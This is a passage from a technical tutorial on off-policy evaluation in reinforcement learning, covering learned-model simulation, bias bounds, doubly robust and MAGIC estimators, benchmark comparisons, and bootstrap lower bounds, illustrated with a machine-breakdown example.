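where $d_t^{\pi_e}(s,a)$ is the probability that the new policy is at the pair $(s,a)$ at step $t$, and $V_{t+1}^{\pi_e}(s')$ is the reward still to come from $s'$. Records matter most at pairs that the new policy visits often and where the outcome decides a lot. For always-fast shifts, that means the early steps. Every shift reaches step 2, and a breakdown there costs 5.7 points of future reward on average. Fewer than half reach step 9, where a breakdown costs one point.

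### Tables, regressions and neural networks

A tabular model treats each state-action pair separately. Its estimates converge to the truth for every pair that keeps recurring in the logged data, but it can't use data from one pair to improve its estimates for another. A robot whose state consists of positions and velocities will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, so evaluating its policy requires a model that generalises. Hanna and colleagues used linear regression for one of their test problems, in which a point mass steers between cliffs towards a goal. The regression predicts the next position and velocity from the current ones and the applied acceleration.

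Neural networks can represent far more complicated dynamics. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) trains a diffusion model on recorded transitions from an unknown behaviour policy. Given a state and an action, the model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a possible next state remains. Repeated runs give different next states, so the model can represent random transitions. The paper uses the model to improve a policy while the policy is running, but the same kind of model could be used for evaluation.

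Many versions of such a flexible model can fit the records about equally well. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that limited data cannot identify the dynamics uniquely, and that predictions may become unreliable away from the recorded pairs. A common response is to train several networks and distrust the predictions they disagree on. This helps where there are few records, but not much if all the networks lack the same piece of information.

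Hanna and colleagues separate two sources of bias in a model's estimate, one of which is missing data. If the records never show some action in some state, the evaluator has to assume the outcome. Madhow and colleagues set the unseen transition probabilities and rewards to zero. In the mountain car problem, Hanna and colleagues assumed that an untried action leaves the car where it is. Since the car loses a point for each step before the goal, this makes the estimate too low.

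In the machine example, the estimate can depend more on the evaluator's assumption than on the records. Suppose the operators had never run two fast steps in a row. If the evaluator fills in zeros for the unseen pair, she estimates that the always-fast policy earns 1 point on the first step and nothing afterwards. If she instead assumes that a working machine keeps working, her estimate is 10. She could not learn which estimate is closer to 7.13 by recording more shifts under the same rule.

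The other source of bias is a model class that doesn't contain the true dynamics. In the cliff problem, the true dynamics are linear with random noise, but Hanna and colleagues also fitted a regression that used the square and cube of each state variable and left out the variable itself. More data brings such a model closer to the best member of its class, which is still wrong. They consider this the more serious problem because the estimate settles on a wrong value however many trajectories the evaluator collects.

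### Leaving out the previous speed

Suppose the evaluator has not noticed that only a second consecutive fast step can break the machine. Her model has two states, working and broken, and one break rate for all fast steps. In the coin-flip records about 0.2 breakdowns occur per shift, against 4.58 fast steps, so with plenty of data the rate settles at 0.0436. Under this model the always-fast policy has the value

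$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}(1 - 0.0436)^{t-1} = \frac{1-(1-0.0436)^{10}}{0.0436} \approx 8.25,$$

about 1.1 points above the truth. Since the old policy's value is 7.79, the model recommends a switch that would make things worse.

She might test the model by predicting the average return of coin-flip shifts that she held back from the fitting. The model predicts 7.71, and the held-out shifts average about 7.79. Most people would accept that. She could even improve the agreement by fitting a separate break rate for each step, which reproduces the old policy's value exactly and makes the prediction for the new policy slightly worse:

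| Model | Coin flip | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| Working or broken, one break rate | 7.71 | 8.25 |
| Working or broken, a break rate for each step | 7.79 | 8.42 |
| With the previous speed in the state | 7.79 | 7.13 |
| True value | 7.79 | 7.13 |

The fitted rate of 0.0436 averages over two kinds of fast step, one with a break rate of 0.1 and the other with a break rate of 0. The mix depends on the old policy. If the operators had chosen fast 90% of the time, the fitted rate would have been about 0.077. So when the state leaves out something that matters, the fitted transition probabilities depend on the behaviour policy and no longer apply to other policies. The estimator doesn't require knowledge of the behaviour policy, but this is an advantage only if the state includes everything that matters.

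The bias disappears once she adds the previous speed to the state. The richer model would also score clearly better on ordinary held-out data, since it assigns the recorded breakdowns a higher probability. But she can make that comparison only if she has already thought of including the previous speed.

### How one-step errors add up

The link between errors in single transitions and the error in a policy's value is a result called the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Its exact form comes from replacing the real environment by the model one step at a time. With no discounting and a known starting state,

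$$\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{E}_{S_t, A_t}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(\hat P(s' \mid S_t, A_t) - P(s' \mid S_t, A_t)\big)\, \hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy $\pi$ visits in the real environment, and $\hat V_{t+1}(s')$ is the total reward the model predicts from $s'$ onward. An error in a transition probability therefore affects the estimate in proportion to how often $\pi$ visits that state and action and how much the predicted reward depends on the next state.

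For the always-fast policy, the working-or-broken model includes a chance of breakdown on step 1, when none can happen, which lowers the estimate by 0.33. On steps 2 to 9, its chance of survival is 0.956 instead of 0.9, which raises the estimate by a total of 1.46. Together, these errors produce the 1.1 points of bias. Under the coin-flip policy, the two kinds of error almost cancel, which is why the held-out average looked so good.

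In practice nobody knows the individual errors, so theorists work with a limit on their size. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose the model's next-state distribution is never further than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a 2026 paper on models for machine-learning agents, gives the finite-horizon result. After $H$ steps, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves, the simulated and real distributions of states differ by at most $\min\{1, H\varepsilon\}$. The reward on step $t$ depends on $t-1$ earlier transitions, so adding up over an episode gives

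$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le r_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,\big(0 + 1 + \dots + (L-1)\big) = r_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The machine's largest one-step error is 0.056, and the formula gives 2.5, a bit more than twice the actual bias.

Writers describe this growth as either linear or quadratic in the length of the episode, and both are right. With discounting, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that count. Jiang's version of the lemma is

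$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\lVert \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends at each pair, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. The error grows linearly as a share of the largest possible return $V_{\max}$. But $V_{\max}$ is itself the largest reward times the effective horizon, which gives the quadratic growth in the survey's statement.

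The simple formula also overcounts, because it keeps adding errors after a simulated episode has already diverged. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error and is exact in the worst case. For the machine, correcting the overcount lowers the figure from 2.5 to about 2.2.

According to Jiang, linear growth in error relative to the largest return is the best one can hope for in general, and many methods without a model do no better. Learned models still have a poor reputation, and many practitioners expect their errors to compound over a long simulation. Jiang's explanation is that people often train the model on a loss that doesn't control the error in the lemma. A typical neural model predicts a single next state and minimises the squared distance to the recorded one. In a video game, a predicted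 image can be very close to the real next frame, pixel by pixel, and still show a situation the game never produces. Jiang cites experiments by Talvitie (2017) in which models of raw pixels generated such impossible frames, often with bad error accumulation afterwards.

A small squared error is good enough if nearby states have nearly the same value, as in many linear control problems, but not if a small difference in state greatly changes the value, as it does for a robot at the edge of a cliff.

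Some methods don't try to predict states accurately and train the model only to predict future rewards from a recorded sequence of actions. Jiang shows how this can fail even with unlimited data. In his example, chance leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A the left action earns 1 and the right action 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The behaviour policy picks actions at random. A false model that always leads to a state B, where both actions earn 1/2, has an average squared error of 1/4. The true model has an error of 1/2, because half the time it simulates the state that did not occur. Training therefore favours the false model, which predicts that a policy that goes left in A and right in C earns 1/2, when it actually earns 1.

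A second mismatch matters more for off-policy evaluation. The lemma averages the model's errors over the states and actions of the new policy, but ordinary fitting makes them small on average over the records. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that such fitting minimises a bound on the error in the *behaviour* policy's value, and that the resulting model may be poor for the new policy. The working-or-broken model is an example.

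### A bound on the bias from logged trajectories

Hanna and colleagues derived a bound that takes this difference between policies into account. Let $p$ be the distribution of the new policy's trajectories in the real environment and $\hat p$ their distribution in the model. The bias is a difference between two averages of the return $g$. If returns lie between 0 and $g_{\max} = L\,r_{\max}$, then

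$$|V(\pi_e) - \hat V(\pi_e)| = \Big|\sum_h \big(p(h) - \hat p(h)\big)\,g(h)\Big| \le g_{\max}\sum_h |p(h) - \hat p(h)| = 2\,g_{\max}\,D_{TV}(p, \hat p),$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which equals half the sum of absolute differences.

Total variation over whole trajectories is hard to estimate, so the next step replaces it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log(p/\hat p)]$. This is the average amount by which a real trajectory's true log-probability exceeds its log-probability under the model. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of this divergence, and Hanna and colleagues use it in the form $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{2 D_{KL}}$.

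The divergence is an average over the new policy's trajectories, and the evaluator has only the old policy's. Importance weighting converts one into the other, which gives their theorem:

$$|\hat V(\pi_e) - V(\pi_e)| \le 2\sqrt{2}\,L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{H \sim \pi_b}\left[\rho_L \log\frac{p(H)}{\hat p(H)}\right]}.$$

The new policy's action probabilities appear in both $p$ and $\hat p$ and cancel. What remains inside the logarithm is a product of one factor for the starting state and one for each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the expectation splits into single steps:

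$$|\hat V(\pi_e) - V(\pi_e)| \le 2\sqrt{2}\,L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\rho_t\,\epsilon(S_t, A_t)\big]}.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the divergence between the true and fitted starting distributions, and $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the divergence between $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. Errors get more weight at state-action pairs that the new policy visits more often than the old one does.

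For the working-or-broken model and the always-fast policy, the divergence comes to about 0.206. Step 1 contributes 0.045 and the later transitions 0.161. With $L = 10$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the published bound is

$$2\sqrt{2} \times 10 \times \sqrt{0.206} \approx 12.8,$$

although no shift can return more than 10.

Part of the excess comes from loose constants. The standard form of Pinsker's inequality is $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, which is half as large as the form in the proof and lowers the bound to 6.4. The factor of 2 in front of $D_{TV}$ is also unnecessary when returns cannot be negative. The model must take any probability it wrongly adds to some trajectories from others, and moving an amount $D_{TV}$ between returns of 0 and 10 changes the average by at most $10\,D_{TV}$. Removing the factor lowers the bound to 3.2. The total variation distance itself is 0.283, so using its exact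 value instead of Pinsker's inequality would only lower the bound to 2.8. The rest of the gap to the actual 1.1 arises because the bound assumes that all the misplaced probability moves between trajectories with returns of 0 and 10.

An evaluator who knew the divergence could subtract 3.2 from 8.25 and get a valid lower bound of about 5. But computing the divergence requires the true transition probabilities, which she doesn't know. Hanna and colleagues therefore replace each divergence with an ordinary training loss, the negative log-likelihood $-\log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ of the recorded next state. On average, this loss equals the divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the next state is even with the correct model. Entropy is never negative for discrete states, so the average loss is at least as large as the divergence and the bound stays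 valid. This guarantee fails for continuous states, where entropy can be negative.

The substitution makes the bound much looser when the environment is random. On always-fast shifts, most of the log-loss comes from the machine's own unpredictability. The loss is about 2.06 per shift for the working-or-broken model and 1.85 for the correct one. Even with the better constants, these losses give bias bounds of 10.1 and 9.6 on a scale of 10, although the correct model has no bias.

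### Weighting the held-out errors

Hanna and colleagues accept that the bound is too loose to subtract from an estimate, so they use it as a guide to when a model is likely to be biased. They advise holding back part of the records, measuring the model's prediction error on them, and multiplying the error on each transition by its importance weight, which estimates how well the model predicts along the new policy's trajectories. If this weighted error is large, they recommend another method.

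How much the check reveals depends on which measure of error one weights. The working-or-broken model's divergence from the truth is about 0.16 per shift on coin-flip records and 0.21 after weighting, an increase too small to cause much concern. Its log-loss rises steeply, from 0.74 to 2.06, but the correct model's log-loss also rises, from 0.58 to 1.85, because always-fast shifts are harder to predict. Log-loss also ignores the direction of errors, so it cannot show that errors that cancelled under the old policy mostly add up under the new one.

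Weighting the breakdowns themselves is more informative. On the weighted held-out records, 8.6% of fast steps end in a breakdown, about twice the model's 4.4%. She can also look at only the early steps, where the weights are small. Of 1,000 coin-flip shifts, about 250 begin with two fast steps. About 25 of these break down on the second step, while the model predicts 11.

Using the weights brings back the difficulties of reweighting, including the need to know the old policy's action probabilities. Hanna and colleagues also say the check cannot be used for deterministic policies, under which most records have zero weight. The machine is an exception because it has only two actions and the old policy tried both often.

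The weights are easy to overlook here, and an earlier version of the paper left them out of one result. In the first version, from 2016, the largest possible weight multiplied an unweighted error, which gives a bound in the hundreds for the machine. The next version put the weights inside the expectation, as in the formulas above. But its last corollary, which turns the theorem into a quantity the evaluator can compute from finitely many trajectories, averaged the log-loss over the records without weighting it. That average measures how well the model fits under the old policy, so it can be small while the estimate of the new policy's value is badly wrong. The 2018 revision includes the weights in the corollary, and Brunskill and Liu are credited there with finding an error. The correction changes the theory of model bias but not the estimator.

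The evaluator can also apply the weights when she fits the model. If she refits the working-or-broken model to weighted records, its break rate becomes 0.086 and its prediction for the always-fast policy falls from 8.25 to 6.90, much closer to 7.13. But its prediction for the coin-flip policy drops to 7.03, far from 7.79, because the break rate is the model's only adjustable number and no single value suits both policies.

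Liu and colleagues developed a more careful form of this idea for deterministic evaluation policies. Plain importance weighting of the training loss is unbiased, but it has high variance in long episodes and discards all records that don't match the new policy. Their training objective gives extra weight to records whose actions have matched the new policy so far, using weights that vary less than importance weights. It adds a penalty if the model's internal description of the state differs too much between matching and non-matching records. It also includes the error on the old policy, so that the remaining data still contribute. On a standard benchmark, models trained this way had substantially lower mean squared error than earlier model-based and importance-sampling estimators, even when the importance-sampling estimators used the true behaviour policy. The models also improved the estimates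 in a simulator of HIV treatment.

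## Combining a learned model with reweighting

The working-or-broken model values the always-fast policy at 8.25, and more data will not bring that down to the true value of 7.13. Reweighting the records gives 7.13 on average, but even the per-decision estimate has a standard deviation of 54 per shift. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's mistakes. Statisticians had long used this idea to protect estimates against badly specified models. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extended it from one-step decisions to whole episodes.

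### The model's prediction plus its weighted errors

The evaluator needs the model's prediction of the new policy's remaining reward in two forms: $\hat V(s)$ starts from state $s$, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ starts from state $s$ with $a$ as the first action. At each recorded step she compares what the model predicted beforehand with the recorded reward plus the model's prediction from the state that followed:

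$$e_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(S_{t+1}) - \hat Q(S_t, A_t).$$

The doubly robust estimate adds these one-step errors to the model's prediction, each multiplied by the importance weight up to its step:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(S_1^i) + \sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t^i\, e_t^i\Big].$$

One coin-flip shift goes fast on steps 1 and 2 and breaks down on step 2. The model's prediction at the start is 8.25. That prediction included some chance of a breakdown on step 1, and none happened, so the first error is +0.33, with a weight of 2. On step 2 the breakdown removes 6.58 points of predicted future reward, with a weight of 4. The shift contributes 8.25 + 0.66 − 26.3, or about −17.4. A shift that begins slow has zero weight throughout and contributes 8.25, while a shift of ten fast steps without a breakdown contributes 93. The corrections average −1.12, which cancels the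 model's bias, so the contributions average 7.13.

This works for any model, as one can see by regrouping the terms. With $\rho_0 = 1$, the estimate equals the per-decision estimate minus

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\rho_t^i\,\hat Q(S_t^i,A_t^i) - \rho_{t-1}^i\,\hat V(S_t^i)\big).$$

In a given state, the next action ratio times $\hat Q$, averaged over the old policy's actions, equals $\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$. If $\hat V(s)$ is exactly this sum, the bracket averages zero at every step, however wrong $\hat Q$ is. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Because its mean is known to be zero and it varies with the estimate, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average.

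The condition linking $\hat V$ to $\hat Q$ is easy to break by accident, for example by training a separate network for each. If $\hat V$ were 0.1 too high in every running state of the machine, the estimate would settle 0.71 too high, which is more than the gap between the two policies.

The evaluator must also use separate records to fit the model and to correct it. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the records into parts, using each part to correct a model fitted to the others, and averaging the results. That way every record contributes to the correction and the estimate stays unbiased.

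The name "doubly robust" refers to the case where the old policy's probabilities are unknown. Suppose the evaluator estimates the operators' chance of choosing fast as 0.475 instead of 0.5. Her per-decision estimate then settles at 9.16, and the doubly robust estimate with the wrong model settles at 6.80. With the correct model, the doubly robust estimate still settles at 7.13, because the wrong weights multiply errors that average zero. The doubly robust estimate therefore settles at the right value if either the probabilities or the model is correct. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a related result for their fitted visitation ratios. When they combine the ratio with a fitted $\hat Q$, their error bound contains the product of the two functions' errors, so halving both errors quarters that term.

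### How much variance the model removes

Jiang and Li's variance formula shows what a good model can and cannot do. When rewards are not random and there is no discounting, the variance for one trajectory is

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(S_t)\mid \text{history}\big)\big] + \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho_{t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}\Big(\tfrac{\pi_e(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid S_t)}\,\Delta(S_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,S_t\Big)\Big],$$

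where "history" means the states and actions before step $t$, and $\Delta = \hat Q - Q$ is the model's error. The first sum comes from chance in the environment, here the breakdowns. The second comes from chance in the old policy's choice of actions, and only this part depends on the model.

For the machine, the first sum is 251. The per-decision estimate is the special case $\hat Q = 0$, where $\Delta$ is as large as the value itself. The second sum is then 2,636. The wrong model reduces it to 33 because the model's error, 1.1 points at the start of a shift, is small compared with the 7 points to be predicted.

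| Estimator | Standard deviation per shift | Shifts for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision | 54 | 46,000 |
| Weighted per-decision | 26 | 11,000 |
| Doubly robust, wrong model | 17 | 4,500 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 16 | 4,000 |
| Simulation alone, correct model | 4.8 | 370 |

The doubly robust rows leave out the records needed to fit the model. Ordinary importance sampling, at 218, is far behind all of these.

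A bad enough model increases the variance. If $\hat Q$ is always twice the true value, $\Delta$ is as large as with no model at all, so the model doesn't reduce the variance. If $\hat Q$ is three times the true value because the model was fitted to rewards in the wrong units, the standard deviation rises to 104. The estimate would still be centred on 7.13, so being unbiased doesn't protect it from the higher variance.

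Even with a perfect model, the standard deviation is still 16, because breakdowns are random and a breakdown on step 9 after eight fast steps carries a weight of 512. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this remaining variance without assuming that the recorded state contains everything relevant. If the evaluator makes that assumption, she can pool shifts that reach the same state by different routes, and a ratio of visits replaces the product of ratios in the lower bound. For the machine, this reduces the required number of shifts from 4,000 to about 530, the same as for simulation with a separate break rate for each step.

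Jiang and Li give a variant, DR-v2, that removes the transition noise by treating the model's transition probabilities as correct. This makes sense if the dynamics are well understood and only the rewards are in doubt. For the machine, the dynamics are in doubt and the rewards are known. DR-v2 corrects only reward errors, so it makes no correction here and returns 8.25.

A lower bound depends on the distribution's shape as well as its spread. Single-shift contributions to the machine's doubly robust estimate range from about −430 to 93, compared with 0 to 2,046 for per-decision weighting, so with 1,000 shifts Hoeffding's inequality subtracts about 20 from the estimate instead of 79. But Thomas and colleagues' truncated bound relied on having no large negative values, and here the extreme values are mostly negative. Jiang and Li consider strict intervals too pessimistic in practice and use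 normal approximations.

In one experiment on mountain car, an algorithm repeatedly proposed new policies and adopted the one with the highest approximate lower bound, provided the bound exceeded the old policy's value. It found considerably better policies with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling, because with importance sampling it rarely accepted a policy that differed much from the old one. Accepting more policies could also mean accepting more bad ones, so the test was repeated with candidates trained to perform badly. With 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same confidence setting.

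### Normalised weights

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weights $\rho_t^i/n$ by $w_t^i = \rho_t^i / \sum_j \rho_t^j$. Their weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator is

$$\text{WDR} = \text{PDWIS} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}\big(w_t^i\,\hat Q(S_t^i,A_t^i) - w_{t-1}^i\,\hat V(S_t^i)\big),$$

with $w_0^i = 1/n$. Like the other weighted forms, it is slightly biased but steadier: for the machine with the wrong model, the large-sample standard deviation falls from 17 to 16. Thomas and Brunskill found much bigger gains in their own tests, where WDR always had the lowest mean squared error of the estimators that used importance weights all the way through. No competitor among them stayed within a factor of ten of it in every test.

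Hanna and colleagues, who built one of their bootstrap methods on WDR, state that the subtracted term has expectation zero. Thomas and Brunskill proved this for ordinary weights, but WDR normalises its weights. Each weight then depends on all the other records, and the expectation only approaches zero as the number of records grows.

The difference shows up with a single trajectory, when every defined weight equals 1. Thomas and Brunskill write that WDR then estimates the old policy's value, as weighted importance sampling does. That is true if $\hat Q$ is zero, but with a perfect model the one-step errors average zero under any weights, so the estimate is centred on the new policy's value. In small samples, the direction of WDR's bias therefore depends on the model and is not necessarily towards the old policy's value.

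### Blending by estimated error

A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. The wrong model's estimate is off by 1.12, while the doubly robust estimate from 100 shifts has a standard error of about 1.7. The wrong model has the smaller root-mean-square error until the evaluator has roughly 200 shifts.

Thomas and Brunskill's MAGIC estimator (short for "model and guided importance sampling combining") tries to find the best mixture from the data. It computes a series of estimates, each of which uses corrected, reweighted records up to some step $j$ and the model's predictions afterwards. At one end of the series is the pure model estimate and at the other is WDR. MAGIC then takes a weighted average $x^\top g$ of these estimates $g$, choosing non-negative weights $x$ that sum to 1 and minimise

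$$x^\top\big(\hat\Omega + \hat b\,\hat b^\top\big)\,x,$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the estimates and $\hat b$ lists their estimated biases. This expression is the estimated variance plus the squared bias.

Suppose we combine only two estimates, one from a model with bias $b$ and negligible variance, and a WDR estimate with variance $v$ and negligible bias. The weight on the model that minimizes mean squared error is $v/(v+b^2)$. For the machine, this weight is about two thirds with 100 shifts and 2% with 10,000.

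But $b$ is the distance between the model's estimate and the true value, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. MAGIC approximates $b$ by the distance from the model's estimate to a confidence interval around WDR, and sets it to zero if the estimate lies inside. (The interval is 10% in the paper's text but 50% in its formula.) With 100 shifts and a 50% interval based on a normal approximation, the model's estimate of 8.25 would fall inside in about four data sets out of ten. MAGIC would then treat the wrong model as unbiased and rely on it almost entirely. Thomas and Brunskill chose this rule because variance is usually the larger problem in small samples. The rule is sensible for keeping average error low but risky for a lower bound, since the model's bias here is upwards.

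They tested the estimators on small problems built to favour either the model or WDR, with 128 trials each. In ModelFail, the model converged to the wrong dynamics, so its error stopped shrinking while WDR's continued to fall. In ModelWin, the model quickly became accurate and had lower error than WDR. MAGIC's error was close to that of the better method in both problems. In a third problem, Hybrid, the model was unreliable only early in each episode, when part of the state was hidden. MAGIC had lower error there than both the model and WDR, and a version that could mix only those two estimates did noticeably worse.

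### What broad comparisons found

Each of these papers tested a new estimator on problems its inventors had picked. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran a much wider comparison in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, testing 33 methods in eight environments, from small tabular problems to an Atari driving game. They varied the episode length, the amount of data and the difference between the policies, repeated each experiment ten times, and used 10,000 runs of the new policy to estimate its true value.

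No method was consistently best. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each method came within 10% of the best performer under a given set of conditions. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) did so most often, in 30.0% of cases. FQE learns $\hat Q$ without a transition model by repeatedly fitting a function to the recorded reward plus the previous fit's prediction at the next state. FQE alone came within 10% in 23.7% of cases, and the best pure reweighting method, weighted per-decision importance sampling, did so in 4.7%.

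Simulation in a learned model could be among the worst of the methods that do not reweight. It did well in tabular problems with plenty of data, but poorly in high-dimensional problems such as mountain car with pixel observations. Voloshin and colleagues attribute the poor results to small errors in the fitted transitions, which compound over long episodes.

Doubly robust methods were often less accurate than the plain prediction they were meant to correct, especially when the environment was random, the policies differed a lot, or the old policy was unknown. The machine example fits this pattern when the model is correct. When Voloshin and colleagues hid part of the state, the corrected methods did substantially better. They also questioned the usual emphasis on episode length. In two scenarios with the same largest possible weight, lengthening the episodes made errors about ten times worse,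 while increasing the per-step difference between the policies made them about a hundred times worse. In the driving game, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no uncorrected method was convincingly more accurate than using the average return in the old policy's records as the estimate.

In 2021, Fu and colleagues published DOPE (deep off-policy evaluation), a benchmark for neural-network methods. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DOPE's two collections of tasks and its three measures: the absolute error, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of policies, and the regret, which is the value lost by picking the policy with the highest estimated value.

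A benchmark's choice of policies can favour some estimators over others. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that the DOPE benchmark took its evaluation policies from different stages of one algorithm's training and added no explicit noise to their actions. The paper's own experiments used policies from two algorithms and added four levels of noise, and per-decision and doubly robust estimates were more accurate than in DOPE. This is expected, because reweighting works worst for deterministic policies.

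Learned models have since done much better on DOPE. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes a 2024 method based on energy-based transition models as the state of the art there, well ahead of earlier methods. That paper proposes a learned model itself, but its assessment suggests that the poor results of 2019 had more to do with the models of the time than with simulation. Newer tests still use much the same design. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares its diffusion-based method with six others, including FQE, doubly robust estimation and a conventional learned model, using ten target policies per evaluation and five random seeds.

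All these comparisons measure the accuracy of point estimates or rankings. A method can do well on all of them and still produce 95% lower bounds that are too high far more than 5% of the time.

### Choosing without running the policy

If no method is always best, the evaluator has to choose one, along with a model and its settings. In most of machine learning, she would compare the candidates on held-out data. But here the held-out records come from the old policy, and the machine's wrong models predict that policy's value almost perfectly.

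Voloshin and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing a method, based on questions such as whether the model class is adequate and whether the environment is random. They concede that an evaluator often cannot answer these questions, recommend the simpler method when in doubt, and call the lack of a systematic selection technique an important gap. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* also skips extensive tuning of FQE and some other estimators because tuning them from logged data alone is itself a research problem. Published rankings therefore partly reflect settings that nobody optimised for the task.

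The average doubly robust correction estimates the model's bias with the sign reversed, so it can be used to test the model. For the working-or-broken model, the expected correction is −1.12, which is more than two standard errors from zero once there are about 900 shifts. Comparing variances is less useful. The variance is 284 with the wrong model and 251 with the correct one, and this difference is hard to detect when a few heavily weighted shifts dominate both figures. More Robust Doubly Robust, one of the methods Voloshin and colleagues compared, fits $\hat Q$ to minimise this variance. It needs importance weights, and its accuracy fell as the policies moved further apart.

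## Bootstrap lower bounds that use learned models

With 1,000 coin-flip shifts, the evaluator's model estimates the value of the always-fast policy with a standard error of about 0.15. That figure depends on the true break rate, which she doesn't know, so she has to judge from one set of records how much the estimate might have differed with another 1,000 shifts. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates this variation without a formula for the standard error.

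### Redrawing the records

The bootstrap treats the records as if they were the whole population of shifts. The evaluator draws shifts from the records at random, replacing each one before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some shifts appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all. She recomputes her estimate from the new sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the recomputed estimates around the original one indicates how far the original might be from the true value.

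Hanna and colleagues turn this into a lower bound with a procedure that accepts any off-policy estimator. It needs $n$ trajectories, an evaluation policy, an allowed error rate $\delta$ and a number of repetitions $B$:

1. Draw $n$ trajectories from the records with replacement.
2. Apply the estimator to them, which gives a value $\hat V_b$.
3. Repeat both steps until there are $B$ such values.
4. Sort the values from lowest to highest and return the one in position $\lfloor \delta B \rfloor$.

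With $B = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is the 100th lowest value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, had already used 2,000 repetitions, following statistical practice. A larger $B$ makes the 5% point more stable but adds no information about the machine.

Suppose the evaluator's 100 shifts include 200 fast steps that followed a fast step, with 20 breakdowns among those steps. Her estimated break rate is 0.1, and the model gives the always-fast policy a value of 7.13. One redrawn sample might contain 24 breakdowns in 205 such steps, which gives 6.76. Another might contain 17 in 196, which gives 7.43. Among 2,000 such samples, the 100th lowest value is about 6.4.

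From 1,000 typical shifts the same procedure gives about 6.9. The truncated exact bound from the same number of shifts was about 0.2.

### Why the error rate is only approximate

Unlike an exact bound, a bootstrap bound aims for an error rate of $\delta$ itself, and its actual rate can be higher or lower. It works if the estimates from resampled records are spread much as estimates from new sets of records would be. This becomes true as the number of records grows, under conditions that depend on the estimator, but it is not guaranteed for a finite sample.

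Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its safety depends on a false but reasonable assumption, and Hanna and colleagues use the term for bootstrap bounds. Both groups point out that medical researchers rely on the bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues add that the bootstrap's extra assumption may matter less than one that exact bounds also make, which is that the environment is a decision process whose rules stay the same over time.

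For the machine, a 95% bound from 100 shifts is wrong about 6% of the time, by a rough calculation. When the records happen to contain few breakdowns, the estimate is too high. The redrawn estimates also vary too little, because an estimated breakdown rate varies less when the rate is lower.

The method fails when there are very few records. About one coin-flip shift in five ends in a breakdown, so 11% of data sets with ten shifts contain no breakdowns, as do 64% of those with two. When a data set has none, every redrawn sample also has none, because it only reuses the recorded shifts. Practically all 2,000 models then have a break rate of zero, and the bound is 10, the highest possible return.

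### Percentile and bias-corrected bounds

The percentile method takes the bound directly from the sorted estimates, and it handles bias badly. If an estimator tends to be 0.2 too high at a given sample size, the estimates from the resampled data tend to be another 0.2 above the original, so the percentile bound includes both errors.

One remedy looks at the differences between the redrawn estimates and the original estimate $\hat V$. If $z_{1-\delta}$ is the value that a share $1-\delta$ of these differences stay below, the lower bound is

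$$\hat V_{\text{low}} = \hat V - z_{1-\delta}.$$

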